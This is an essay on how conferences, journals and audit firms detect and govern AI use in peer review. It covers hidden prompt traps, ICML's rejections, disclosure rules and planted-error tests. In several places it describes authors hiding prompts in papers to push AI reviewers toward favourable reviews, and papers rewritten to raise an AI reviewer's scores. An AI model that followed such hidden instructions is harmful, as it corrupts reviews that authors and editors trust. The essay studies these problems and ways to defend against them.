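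The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports objections from two reviewers who found the prompts. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not fix the larger problems of peer review. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because their failures are the most visible.

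Auer also said that he sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which made some of the instructions visible. Authors have hidden prompts in papers to get favourable reviews from AI tools, and he assumed this was another case. He initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew his objection after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. That does not protect authors whose reviewers make the same assumption Auer did and never contact the committee.

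The organisers' main reply is that the method works. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that the method had identified hundreds of reviewers using AI against the rules, and that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" in his years of working on peer review. Shah helped to develop the method and co-authored the studies by Saha and by Kim, so much of the published evidence about it comes from people involved in it. In the ICML survey, several respondents praised the test but thought it was "already obsolete".

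The objection about trust is weaker when the organisers announce the test. ICML's test was public, and the reviewers the conference punished had agreed not to use LLMs. NeurIPS said it could not discuss its prompts in detail without making them less effective.

It is also unclear whether NeurIPS can offer the same protection against false accusations. The Transmitter reports that NeurIPS's phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, it could not rely on ICML's guarantee, which requires choosing phrases at random from a large dictionary.

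### Records of the work

An organisation can also record how a review is written. The records can show what the finished text doesn't, such as whether the reviewer had objections of his own before he asked the model for more. But keeping them means monitoring reviewers who may have done nothing wrong.

A log from an approved AI tool is the most direct record. It can show what the reviewer asked, when he asked it and what the model output. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, some reviewers proposed that conferences provide a vetted tool with logging. Kim and colleagues think the data would be useful, if reviewers consent to its collection, but caution that reviewers could still use other tools. An empty log might mean that the reviewer worked alone or that he used ChatGPT on his phone. The log also has to include the model's full answers. Song could not verify some reviews in his experiment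 because his records lacked the raw output.

Logged questions may contain unpublished research or a client's accounts, and they can reveal what a reviewer does not understand. A reviewer who expects his manager to read the log may stop asking basic questions, even where the rules allow them, or ask them somewhere else. A company could reduce these risks by restricting access to the log, deleting it after a fixed period and opening it only when it has a specific reason to doubt a review.

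Many word processors save an editing history that shows how a text developed. Notes that grow over an afternoon, with deletions and corrections, suggest that the reviewer was writing them, though he could have been typing out a model's answer by hand. Six finished comments that appear in one second suggest pasting, but he may have drafted them in another program. Collecting old drafts could also punish reviewers for thoughts they wrote down while working, such as harsh remarks about a colleague that they sensibly removed.

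Time records are useful mainly in extreme cases. The analyst's forty-page report might contain 14,000 words, which would take most people about an hour to read. If the reviewer had it open for only four minutes, he cannot have read it all, unless he could download or print it. A long time proves little either, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. Constant timing is also intrusive, and it could put slow readers and people who work irregular hours under suspicion.

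Questioning the reviewer tests his understanding more directly. A manager could ask him to explain one of his six comments, then ask about something they did not cover, such as why the supplier's revenue rose. A reviewer who had only passed on the model's list might struggle with the second question. But so might one who read the report and forgot the details, or who explains himself badly under pressure or in a second language. Someone who delegated the review can also study the report before the meeting, so good answers show only that he understands it now, not how he wrote the review. That may be enough for the director.

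In the Avianca case, questioning established that LoDuca had read none of the cited decisions, but it did not establish when Schwartz had asked ChatGPT about one of them. A complete log with dates would have shown when he asked.

A conversation does not have to create a permanent record, so it can be less intrusive than logging everything a reviewer types. But it takes time, and it may feel like an interrogation if managers question only the people they suspect. Choosing reviews at random would make this less likely and give the organisation a fairer picture of its reviewers as a group.

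Disclosure forms require fewer resources. Kim and colleagues suggest that reviewers could describe how they used a model, for example to help verify a particular theorem. ICLR already required reviewers to disclose LLM use in 2026. A form depends on honesty, but honest reviewers can use it to explain a detector's flag, and a dishonest answer is a specific statement that later evidence might contradict.

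### Evidence about a person, a group or a process

The table sets out the most that each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | About a person | About a group | About the process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label from a text detector | A model probably chose much of the wording | A rough rate of AI-written text | Very little, because wording does not show who judged the work |
| Comparison of criticisms | Grounds for a question, but not for an accusation | Whether reviews are becoming more alike | Whether the review added to what a model would find |
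| Hidden phrases in a review | Output from a model that read the document almost certainly reached the review | A minimum number of cases | That a model took part, but not whether a person also read the work |
| Log of an approved tool | What the person asked that tool, and when | How reviewers use that tool | Whether a recorded human view came before the model's |
| Editing history and time | That the person pasted text or could not have read everything | How common such cases are | Whether a full reading was possible |
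| Answers to questions | What the person understands now | How many reviewers can explain their reviews, if the sample is random | Whether someone can defend the verdict |

Hidden phrases are the only evidence here with a mathematical limit on the probability of a chance match. Gusev writes that detector labels must not be used to justify action against an individual reviewer. Saha and colleagues found that conferences that use detectors to flag suspicious reviews typically act only when they have evidence they can verify, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper. Such a reference is good evidence that the reviewer failed to check it, whether a person or a model wrote it.

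Combining kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two detectors that analyse wording, like the pair ICLR used, may both mistake the same polished review for a generated one. A flag is more convincing if the reviewer also had the paper open for only four minutes and cannot explain his main objection.

An organisation can test whether reviews catch mistakes by planting an error in a document and checking whether the reviewer reports it. This test requires none of the evidence above, and the organisation doesn't have to decide whether a person or a model wrote the review.

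## Bans, permissions and penalties

Most conferences and journals regulate what reviewers may do with a model, rather than planting errors to test whether a review works. Their rules range from complete bans to disclosure requirements, and few venues can check whether reviewers comply.

### What the rules forbid

In May 2026, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues collected the reviewer rules of 63 conferences on AI and related fields and 48 leading medical journals for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026).

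| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI use | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| The venue runs AI reviews itself | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences with partial rules mainly allowed help with language. Of the 18 medical journals with partial rules, 15 forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript.

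The partial rules also differ in the kinds of help they allow. According to Kim and colleagues, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several computing conferences limit reviewers to corrections of grammar, spelling and clarity. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-technology conferences, also permits tools that help check proofs. A reviewer who asks a model whether a theorem holds may therefore break the rules at one venue but not at another.

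The table below compares the rules at three large machine-learning conferences.

| Rule | What reviewers may not do | How organisers enforce it | What they take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2026, ban | Use an LLM, except inside tools such as search engines and grammar checkers | Hidden phrases, with rejection of the reviewer's own paper | That reviewers don't reword a model's output |
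| ICML 2026, permissive | Ask for criticisms, an outline or a draft | Penalties for invented content and poor reviews | What the reviewer asked the model |
| ICLR 2026 | Use an LLM without disclosing it | Text detectors, then a check by area chairs | That reviewers disclose everything |
| ICLR 2027 | Use an LLM without handing in their own assessment and the exchange with the model | Text detectors, and comparison of the two versions | That the reviewer's own assessment came first |
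| NeurIPS 2026 | Use any LLM but the conference's own, and that only on certain papers | Hidden prompts, with rejection of papers for gross negligence | That reviewers don't consult other tools unseen |

### ICML's 497 rejected papers

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. While planning the 2026 rules, the organisers heard from senior researchers who thought a complete ban was unrealistic and from others who thought delegating reviews was destroying authors' trust. Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed past reviewers. The survey closest to the final rules had only 74 responses, of which about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing LLMs.

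The organisers therefore adopted both policies. Authors could require the ban for their paper, but those who also reviewed had to be willing to work under it. At sign-up, the ban was less popular than the survey had suggested: 16.2% of reviewers preferred it, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy, and the rest would accept either. Authors required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers.

ICML could punish violations because it requires each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer. If the hidden phrases appeared in a review that person submitted under the ban, ICML rejected the authors' paper without finishing the review process for it. It rejected 497 papers this way in March 2026, about 2% of all submissions.

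Accounts differ on how many reviewers this involved because the organisers corrected their announcement. In the original post, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the 497 rejected papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. On 26 March they corrected the post to explain that 506 was the total number of reviewers caught. The rejected papers belonged to 398 of them, and the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

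So about a fifth of the reviewers caught lost no paper through this penalty, while many co-authors lost a paper because of someone else's review. ICML could have imposed a wider penalty, since its *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to reject every paper that an offending reviewer has co-authored. ICML also deleted the flagged reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, so area chairs had to find replacements.

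The same phrases appeared in nearly 1,000 reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML took no action against those reviewers. Some of them might only have asked a model to polish their text, which the policy allowed. A complete ban forbids many harmless uses. Banning only delegation would avoid this and still target the behaviour that matters, but organisers usually cannot observe delegation, whereas they can enforce part of a complete ban.

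Journals would struggle to copy the penalty, because a journal's reviewers often have no paper of their own under consideration there.

### Disclosure at ICLR and a supervised model at NeurIPS

Besides requiring disclosure in 2026, ICLR held reviewers responsible for falsehoods in their reviews and threatened to reject the papers of those who broke either rule. After complaints in November 2025 about machine-written reviews, ICLR said it would use text detectors only to select reviews for closer inspection. It asked authors to report invented references and false claims, with evidence.

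ICLR also warned reviewers about hidden instructions from authors. If an author hides a request for a positive review and a reviewer's model follows it, ICLR treats the result as collusion and holds both the author and the reviewer accountable, even though the reviewer might never have seen the request.

ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit a review to also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers may read these, but the paper's authors will not. ICLR treats it as misrepresentation if a reviewer used AI to write the original assessment, or if the final review differs substantially from that assessment.

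This rule addresses much more directly who judged the paper. Under it, the reviewer of the analyst's report would have had to submit his own notes along with the model's six comments. The rule also makes detectors more useful, because AI-polished text causes many of their false positives and the original assessment should contain none. But a reviewer can still write the "original" after reading the model's criticisms, or not disclose the model at all.

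The NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids LLM use except on designated papers, where reviewers may use only a model that the conference provides. This is stricter than the rule The Transmitter reported, which allowed chatbots for background research. The organisers may have changed the rule, since the handbook warned that details of a planned experiment could change.

In that experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteers to one of three conditions for each paper they review: no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The system logs every exchange, so this experiment, unlike the ICML trial, will show what participants asked the conference's model.

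### Confidentiality

Some bans are meant mainly to protect confidentiality rather than to control who judges the work. Authors submit unpublished research on the understanding that reviewers will not share it. A reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or use it for training.

A reviewer who asks a public chatbot to correct the grammar of a paragraph describing a paper's main result breaches confidentiality, even if he wrote the whole review himself. He can also delegate the entire review without a breach by using a model that runs on his own computer. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for a computer-architecture conference, ban reviewers from using these tools at all because even a draft review can reveal a paper's contents. According to the guidelines, reviewers are also supposed to destroy their copies of papers, which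 is hard to enforce once a model has received one.

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, citing confidentiality, prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques.

ICML's permissive policy let reviewers upload papers to services that did not train on them and limited how long they kept them. The organisers admitted they could not realistically enforce these conditions. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, reviewers gave the subscription type for 333 of the tools they named, and only 16.2% were enterprise or university versions. Some of the rest may have complied, because ICML also accepted consumer subscriptions if the user had opted out of training.

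A secure model removes the confidentiality objection but does not make the review independent. The company in the supplier example could license a private model for its staff, and that model could still overlook the land sale, first in its original work and again when staff use it to check that work.

### Rules for auditors

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has been more permissive than most journals. In March 2026 it published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

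The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories:

- **Deficient output:** the tool gets something wrong, as when a model treats the land sale as ordinary revenue.
- **Misuse of output:** the tool is right but the auditor misreads the result. In the FRC's example, a tool summarises the lease clauses in some contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts.
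- **Non-compliant methodology:** the firm's own procedures allow a use of AI that fails to meet auditing standards, even if the tool works and staff follow instructions.

Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output by designing the system for its task, testing and certifying it before use, training staff and setting rules for using it, and having people review its output and oversee its operation. The FRC leaves the balance between these measures to professional judgement. For instance, if a tool performs consistently well in testing, a firm may reasonably review its output less extensively.

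The guidance also recommends having one LLM review another's work, because different models may have different capabilities and biases. It says even the same LLM can provide "meaningful review" if the firm prompts it with different priorities and objectives from those used for the writing.

The experiments on self-review partly support this. One extra sentence of instructions helped Dong's auditor flag more faulty programs, but changing only the style of a prompt did little in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. To help, new instructions probably have to point the model to something it would otherwise ignore. A request to look for one-off items in revenue might expose the land sale, but someone has to think of it. Meaningful review is also a lower standard than independent review.

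The FRC suggests that human reviewers form their own view of at least part of the work. An auditor checking an AI-generated list of risks, for example, might draw up a separate list and compare the two. This is advice to firms rather than a fixed requirement, and it is written for the technical teams that develop the firms' AI tools, so it does less to stop a partner from privately asking a chatbot to review the audit file.

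The accountancy profession has also drafted ethical rules on AI use. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* describes a draft statement that the CCAB, a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, issued for consultation in June 2026. The draft warns of a self-interest threat when accountants use AI to cut costs at the expense of quality, and of a self-review threat when a firm uses an AI system that it helped to design. A similar worry applies when a model checks text that it wrote. The draft advises accountants to tell clients how they use AI, validate the AI's inputs and outputs, and use only secure, enterprise-grade tools.

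### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that authors submit their work for their peers' judgement, and that a reviewer who passes on a model's verdict has not provided that judgement. Some ICML respondents also worried that everyone using the same tools would reduce the range of views. Others expected any permitted use to expand, because a reviewer who may ask a model to explain a paper could easily go on to ask what is wrong with it.

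Opponents reply that organisers can't stop people from consulting a model in private. Some ICML respondents said unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". A ban can also drive away volunteers. In ICML's 2025 surveys, about 40% of respondents said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing.

Kim and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer a different policy if reviewers did not fully comply, and only 29 of 723 respondents explicitly said yes. Some of those 29 wanted a complete ban, and others wanted broad permission.

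### Whether bans teach concealment

The ICML trial provides some evidence against a stronger objection, that bans mainly lead reviewers to hide their AI use. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, about 65% of reviews contained detectable AI text under the permissive policy and 52% under the ban. The gap was slightly larger across all papers, but that comparison includes reviewers who chose their policy, and those who prefer a ban probably use models less anyway.

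A reduction of about a fifth is a real effect, but about four-fifths of the reviews remained. If most of those involved an LLM and not just a grammar checker, LLM use continued in violation of the ban more often than the ban prevented it.

Part of the reduction could still be concealment, because reviewers can reword a model's answers. Concealment is unlikely to explain all of it, since most of the non-users who gave a reason in the survey cited the policy. This evidence is not enough to conclude either that bans mainly teach concealment or that ICML's ban worked well.

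Evidence from journals is weaker still. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. Researchers can't tell whether the policies had any effect unless they know when each journal adopted its policy and what the trend was before.

### Judging the review instead of the tool

Another approach is to permit AI and hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews. The quantum-information conference QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets reviewers use AI if they read and judge the submission themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on, and disclose what they did. Organisers can't observe whether reviewers do all of this, but they can penalise false claims, invented references and empty reviews without having to prove whether a person or an AI wrote them.

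The approach can also give reviewers a chance to improve. At NeurIPS, area chairs flag poor reviews, and the reviewer must then address the problems. As a penalty, the conference may reject a reviewer's own papers, but only for gross negligence. This seems fairer than punishing a careful reviewer for using AI to polish a sentence.

Organisers must be able to recognise a good review, which is difficult. In the ICML trial, each additional 1,000 characters of review length was associated with a 0.20 increase in area chairs' ratings, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Better reviewers may write more, but when Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 ICLR papers, its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. Area chairs who mistake length for care would therefore reward reviewers who delegate to AI. Even a careful area chair can check only the criticisms a review makes, unless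 they read the paper closely enough to notice what the review missed.

### A labelled AI review beside the human ones

A conference can also provide AI reviews itself. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, which let readers see what the human reviewers had added. People still gave the scores and made the decisions.

Baumann and colleagues report that participants in the AAAI pilot preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors and raising points they had not considered. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. These opinions don't show whether AAAI accepted better papers.

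Support for official AI-generated reviews depends on how researchers ask about them. Among ICML respondents, 53.9% favoured some form of pilot, but only 22.2% wanted AI reviews for every submission. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews until they preserve the diversity of expert opinion and authors cannot raise a paper's score without improving its science. Even then, conferences would have to settle who is accountable for mistakes and show that automation improves outcomes.

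To test the first condition, they measured how similar reviews were in meaning and wording, on a scale where 1 is identical. AI agents' reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. Some criticisms were almost interchangeable, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

In the second condition, the researchers gave an LLM each paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher, although no person had checked or improved the research. Anyone submitting a real paper could do this openly, because most conferences allow AI help with writing.

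This is a strong argument against replacing human reviewers, but a weaker one against adding one labelled AI review alongside theirs. If the AI review carried no score, authors would also gain less from rewriting a paper to please the model, though flattering comments could still influence an area chair. The greater risk may be that human reviewers copy the AI review, since they would no longer need a chatbot to get one. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, avoids this in its 2026 experiment by showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviewers.

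An extra review also takes time to read. Fichtl and colleagues found that one GPT-5 review covered about 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised in ICLR papers, while one human review covered about 27% of those raised by the other reviewers. But GPT-5 typically listed 36 points, while a human reviewer listed 11, and the two did about equally well when the researchers compared equal numbers of weaknesses. Area chairs would have to decide which of the 36 points matter, and some already have a model combine the reviews for them.

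## Designing a review that stays independent

Human reviewers can still copy an official AI review when they are given one, and a company that gives its staff an approved model has the same problem. To keep a second opinion, an organisation has to have someone judge the work before seeing a model's assessment of it. Some measures that could help have experimental support, mostly from medicine and laboratory tasks, while others are only inferred from how reviews fail.

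### A written judgement before any model

The reviewer reads the report and its sources, then writes down his verdict, his main objections and anything he could not assess. The review system locks this version and records the time before it shows him a model's comments. If he then changes his mind, he adds the change and his reason below the original.

This order is meant to prevent anchoring. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews experiments in which withholding the AI's advice, or making people commit to an answer first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the advice did. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A model's explanation is therefore most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check quickly, such as a page number.

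Judging first may add little time to a review. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's took no longer overall than those who saw the AI's findings immediately. But they rarely revised their findings when the AI's differed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion on those differences. A firm could require reviewers to write a short reply to each serious point in the model's output that they reject, though nobody has tested whether that would help.

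The model should receive the report without the reviewer's notes. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases from their trial with doctors. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when doctors had pasted in their own answers, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

ICLR used a human-first order in 2025, giving reviewers AI feedback only after they had submitted their reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews, 43% of which received suggestions. According to Kim and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The trial shows that a large conference can use this order, but not that reviewers found more errors in the papers, because the feedback was about their reviews. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific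 discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a more direct test but reports no results yet. Participants would lock an initial review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time.

Some reviewers will dislike the delay. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar of two tools, one that opened with an AI review and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the AI-led version, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A lock also can't stop reviewers from privately asking a chatbot before they write their initial judgement.

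### Records and an approved tool

Each report needs a record of the people and models that worked on it. The analyst notes which model and version produced the draft, and which parts she wrote or checked herself. The reviewer notes any model he consulted, when, and what he asked for. Anyone relying on the report can then see whether the same model wrote and reviewed it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for AI companies' research. For a random sample of AI-generated outputs, a company would log whether a person reviewed the output, what kind of review it was, and how much AI assisted. It would also log any defects found later, how serious each one was, and how long it took to discover. Over time, the company could learn which kinds of review let errors through. Such records are harder to keep when people and models write the work together.

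In an example from the FRC, an auditor uses an AI tool to summarise a company's board minutes. The auditor records in the audit file that the tool was used and how the summary affected later work and conclusions, and must also read the minutes. Software reviewers also want to know who is responsible. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Neither the example nor the survey tests whether records improve reviews, so recommending them is an inference.

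People forget to fill in forms or fill them in incompletely, but an approved tool can log its own use automatically. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that AAAI's system kept logs when it generated AI reviews for 22,977 papers. Firms can also supply a library of tested prompts, as the FRC suggests.

The firm has to pay for the tool, restrict access to its logs and make it good enough that people use it. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to their employer's approved ones.

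### A different model that can do the job

A model from another developer can review the draft after the human reviewer has locked in a judgement. Earlier experiments suggest that this second model's ability matters at least as much as its difference from the model that wrote the draft, so the firm should test candidates on documents with known errors before choosing one.

Helpful-sounding comments are a poor substitute for that test. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a code-review tool, were useful, but that the tool detected only 8.1% of known defects. The best systems detected about a third of them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open models designed to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors that researchers had planted in such papers. The strongest systems found more than half of even the subtle errors.

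Several AI systems together can catch more errors than one alone. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so it may help for a human reader to ask what a report leaves out.

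Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling the output of many systems also pools their false alarms. If a reviewer has to spend an hour dismissing bad objections, that time may cost more than the licence.

### Checks that need no model's opinion

A reviewer can check some claims without relying on anyone's judgment, by running a program's tests, recalculating a total from the original figures, or opening the document that a report cites. These checks can catch errors that look plausible to both the model and the reader.

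Generic checking often fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced code with defects that caused no visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, because they either ran checks that could not expose them or misread evidence that did. A useful check would give a different result if the claim were false.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much looking things up helps, with AI reviewers in place of people. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or an earlier period. With one lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, but with nine it caught them all. Each lookup cost 3 minutes in the experiment, and an error that escaped cost 10 hours. Checking all nine therefore pays when the share of drafts with an error is above

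(9 × 3 minutes) / 600 minutes = 4.5%

The same calculation works for any firm that can estimate its own costs, provided the lookups really do catch the errors.

Software can do part of the review. The FRC suggests rules that require an AI tool's output to cite its sources, stay within plausible ranges and contain figures that agree with each other. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a system that rejects outputs with an invalid structure before it counts the votes of several models, so a majority vote cannot override the rule.

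The errors a check can catch depend on the source it uses. Tracing the largest receipts to their contracts would expose the land sale, which comparing the report with the supplier's accounts would miss. A person should also decide what each check tests, since a drafting model that misunderstands revenue could repeat the mistake in a test it writes.

### Limits on workload

A firm can limit how many full reviews a person does in a day and how long each document may be. These limits are meant to relieve the pressure that Kim et al. and Rosbach et al. linked to reliance on AI. Neither study tested such limits, so their effect on delegation is an inference.

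The number of documents people review can understate the effort involved. Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that coding agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The choice of AI system also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%.

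With a limit, the firm has to hire more reviewers, produce fewer reports or accept that nobody will read some of them in full.

### Planting errors to measure the review

A firm can follow all these procedures and still not know whether its reviews catch mistakes. To find out, it can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers report:

1. A coordinator copies a finished draft, changes one thing in the copy and records the change where reviewers can't see it.
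2. A reviewer receives the copy as part of their normal work and reviews it in the usual way.
3. The coordinator checks whether the review identifies the change, then tells the reviewer what it was.
4. The analyst applies the reviewer's other comments to the clean original. A second person confirms that the planted error is gone before the firm releases the report.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's scientific judgement, similarly starts from a verified reference and introduces one known change. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) considers how organisations might show that they meet the EU's oversight rules, and contrasts checklists with tests of whether people detect bad output and override it. The tests are more informative but take expertise to run.

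Suppose a reviewer receives 30 reports with one planted error each and finds 12 of the errors. The estimated catch rate, p, is 12/30, or 40%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion from n trials, known as the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.4 and n = 30, it runs from about 25% to 58%. A colleague who found 18 of 30 would not be clearly better, because a gap that large could easily be due to chance. Even 40 out of 100 would leave a range of about 31% to 50%.

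The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If he reported 20 real errors in the same 30 reports, and found real errors as often as planted ones, the reports contained about 20/0.4, or 50, so he missed about 30. The ends of the interval give a range of 15 to 61 missed errors. Real errors may well be harder to find than planted ones, in which case he missed more.

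#### Realistic errors

Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines project images of weapons onto pictures of real luggage, as many countries require. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. Of these, 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

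Reports have the same problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that AI systems generally detected blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so a firm could raise its catch rate just by planting more blatant ones. The best source of errors to plant is probably the firm's own record of errors that got through review. The coordinator should also plant omissions by deleting material, given what Litvak's systems missed.

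Planted errors may make people more alert, but perhaps only to errors of the same kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials with known targets raised the share of real targets they found, from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment. When all the added targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. Searching for a letter is much simpler than reviewing a report, but a firm that plants only wrong totals might train its staff to check only totals.

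#### Deceiving staff

Reviewers who discover secret tests may feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. The firm can tell them in advance that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, without saying which reports contain the errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the *BMJ* asked 607 reviewers to take part in its experiment with planted errors.

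At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their detection rate is too low. An individual score of 12 out of 30 is too imprecise for most decisions about someone's job. Using the results to improve the process is safer, at least until the firm has many more of them.

#### When the model finds them too

A reviewer who pastes every report into a model can also catch planted errors. The coordinator therefore runs the drafting model on the same 30 reports to measure what the person adds. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of the 30 errors and the model finds 14, with 10 found by both. The reviewer has then found only 2 of the 16 errors that the model missed, or 12.5%. Another reviewer who also finds 12 errors, but whose 12 include 6 that the model missed, adds three times as much.

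That comparison fits the purpose of a second reader better than the overall catch rate does. But it needs more planted errors, because with 2 out of 16 the interval runs from about 3% to 36%. The model's answers also vary between runs, so the coordinator should run the model several times and count an error as missed only if no run finds it.

### One firm before and after

Alder Advisory is an invented firm that assesses suppliers for its clients. Each month a model drafts 100 reports, analysts tidy them, and three reviewers share 120 hours to check them. That allows 72 minutes for each forty-page report, which is enough to read it once but not to examine the accounts behind it. Most reviewers paste the report back into the model that drafted it, pass on its comments and sign.

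The redesign uses the same 120 hours. In the table, "tested elsewhere" means experiments on a different task support the measure, and "inferred" means the reasoning is plausible but untested.

| Step | Before | After | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | Nobody records the model | The file names the model, its version and the analyst's own contributions | Inferred |
| Checking figures | The reviewer trusts the draft | Staff trace five key figures in every report to source documents | Tested elsewhere, with AI reviewers |
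| Human judgement | The reviewer starts from the model's comments | For 20 reports, the reviewer reads everything and locks a verdict first | Tested elsewhere, in medicine |
| AI review | The drafting model's comments appear under the reviewer's name | A capable model from another developer reviews every report, with its comments labelled | Partly tested, on code and papers with known errors |
| Use of AI tools | Reviewers use any chatbot | Reviewers use one approved tool that logs questions and answers | Inferred |
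| Workload | Reviewers take whatever arrives | Nobody does more than one full reading a day | Inferred |
| Measuring | The firm counts signatures | The firm plants three errors a month | Tested elsewhere, in visual search |
| Signing | "Reviewed" | "Read in full before any AI review" or "Key figures checked; not read in full" | Inferred |

Nobody has tested the whole combination. Alder could introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its reports and compare the errors that clients and staff later find in each half.

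### Where the reading time should go

A full reading, including the accounts, takes four hours. Even if Alder did nothing else, it could afford only 30 a month. Under the new process, it spends its time like this:

| Use of reviewers' time | Reports | Hours a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing five figures, at 3 minutes each | 100 | 25 |
| Full readings of the reports with the highest stakes | 15 | 60 |
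| Full readings of reports drawn at random from the rest | 5 | 20 |
| Preparing and removing planted errors | 3 of the 20 above | 3 |
| Resolving objections, including the AI reviewer's | As needed | 12 |

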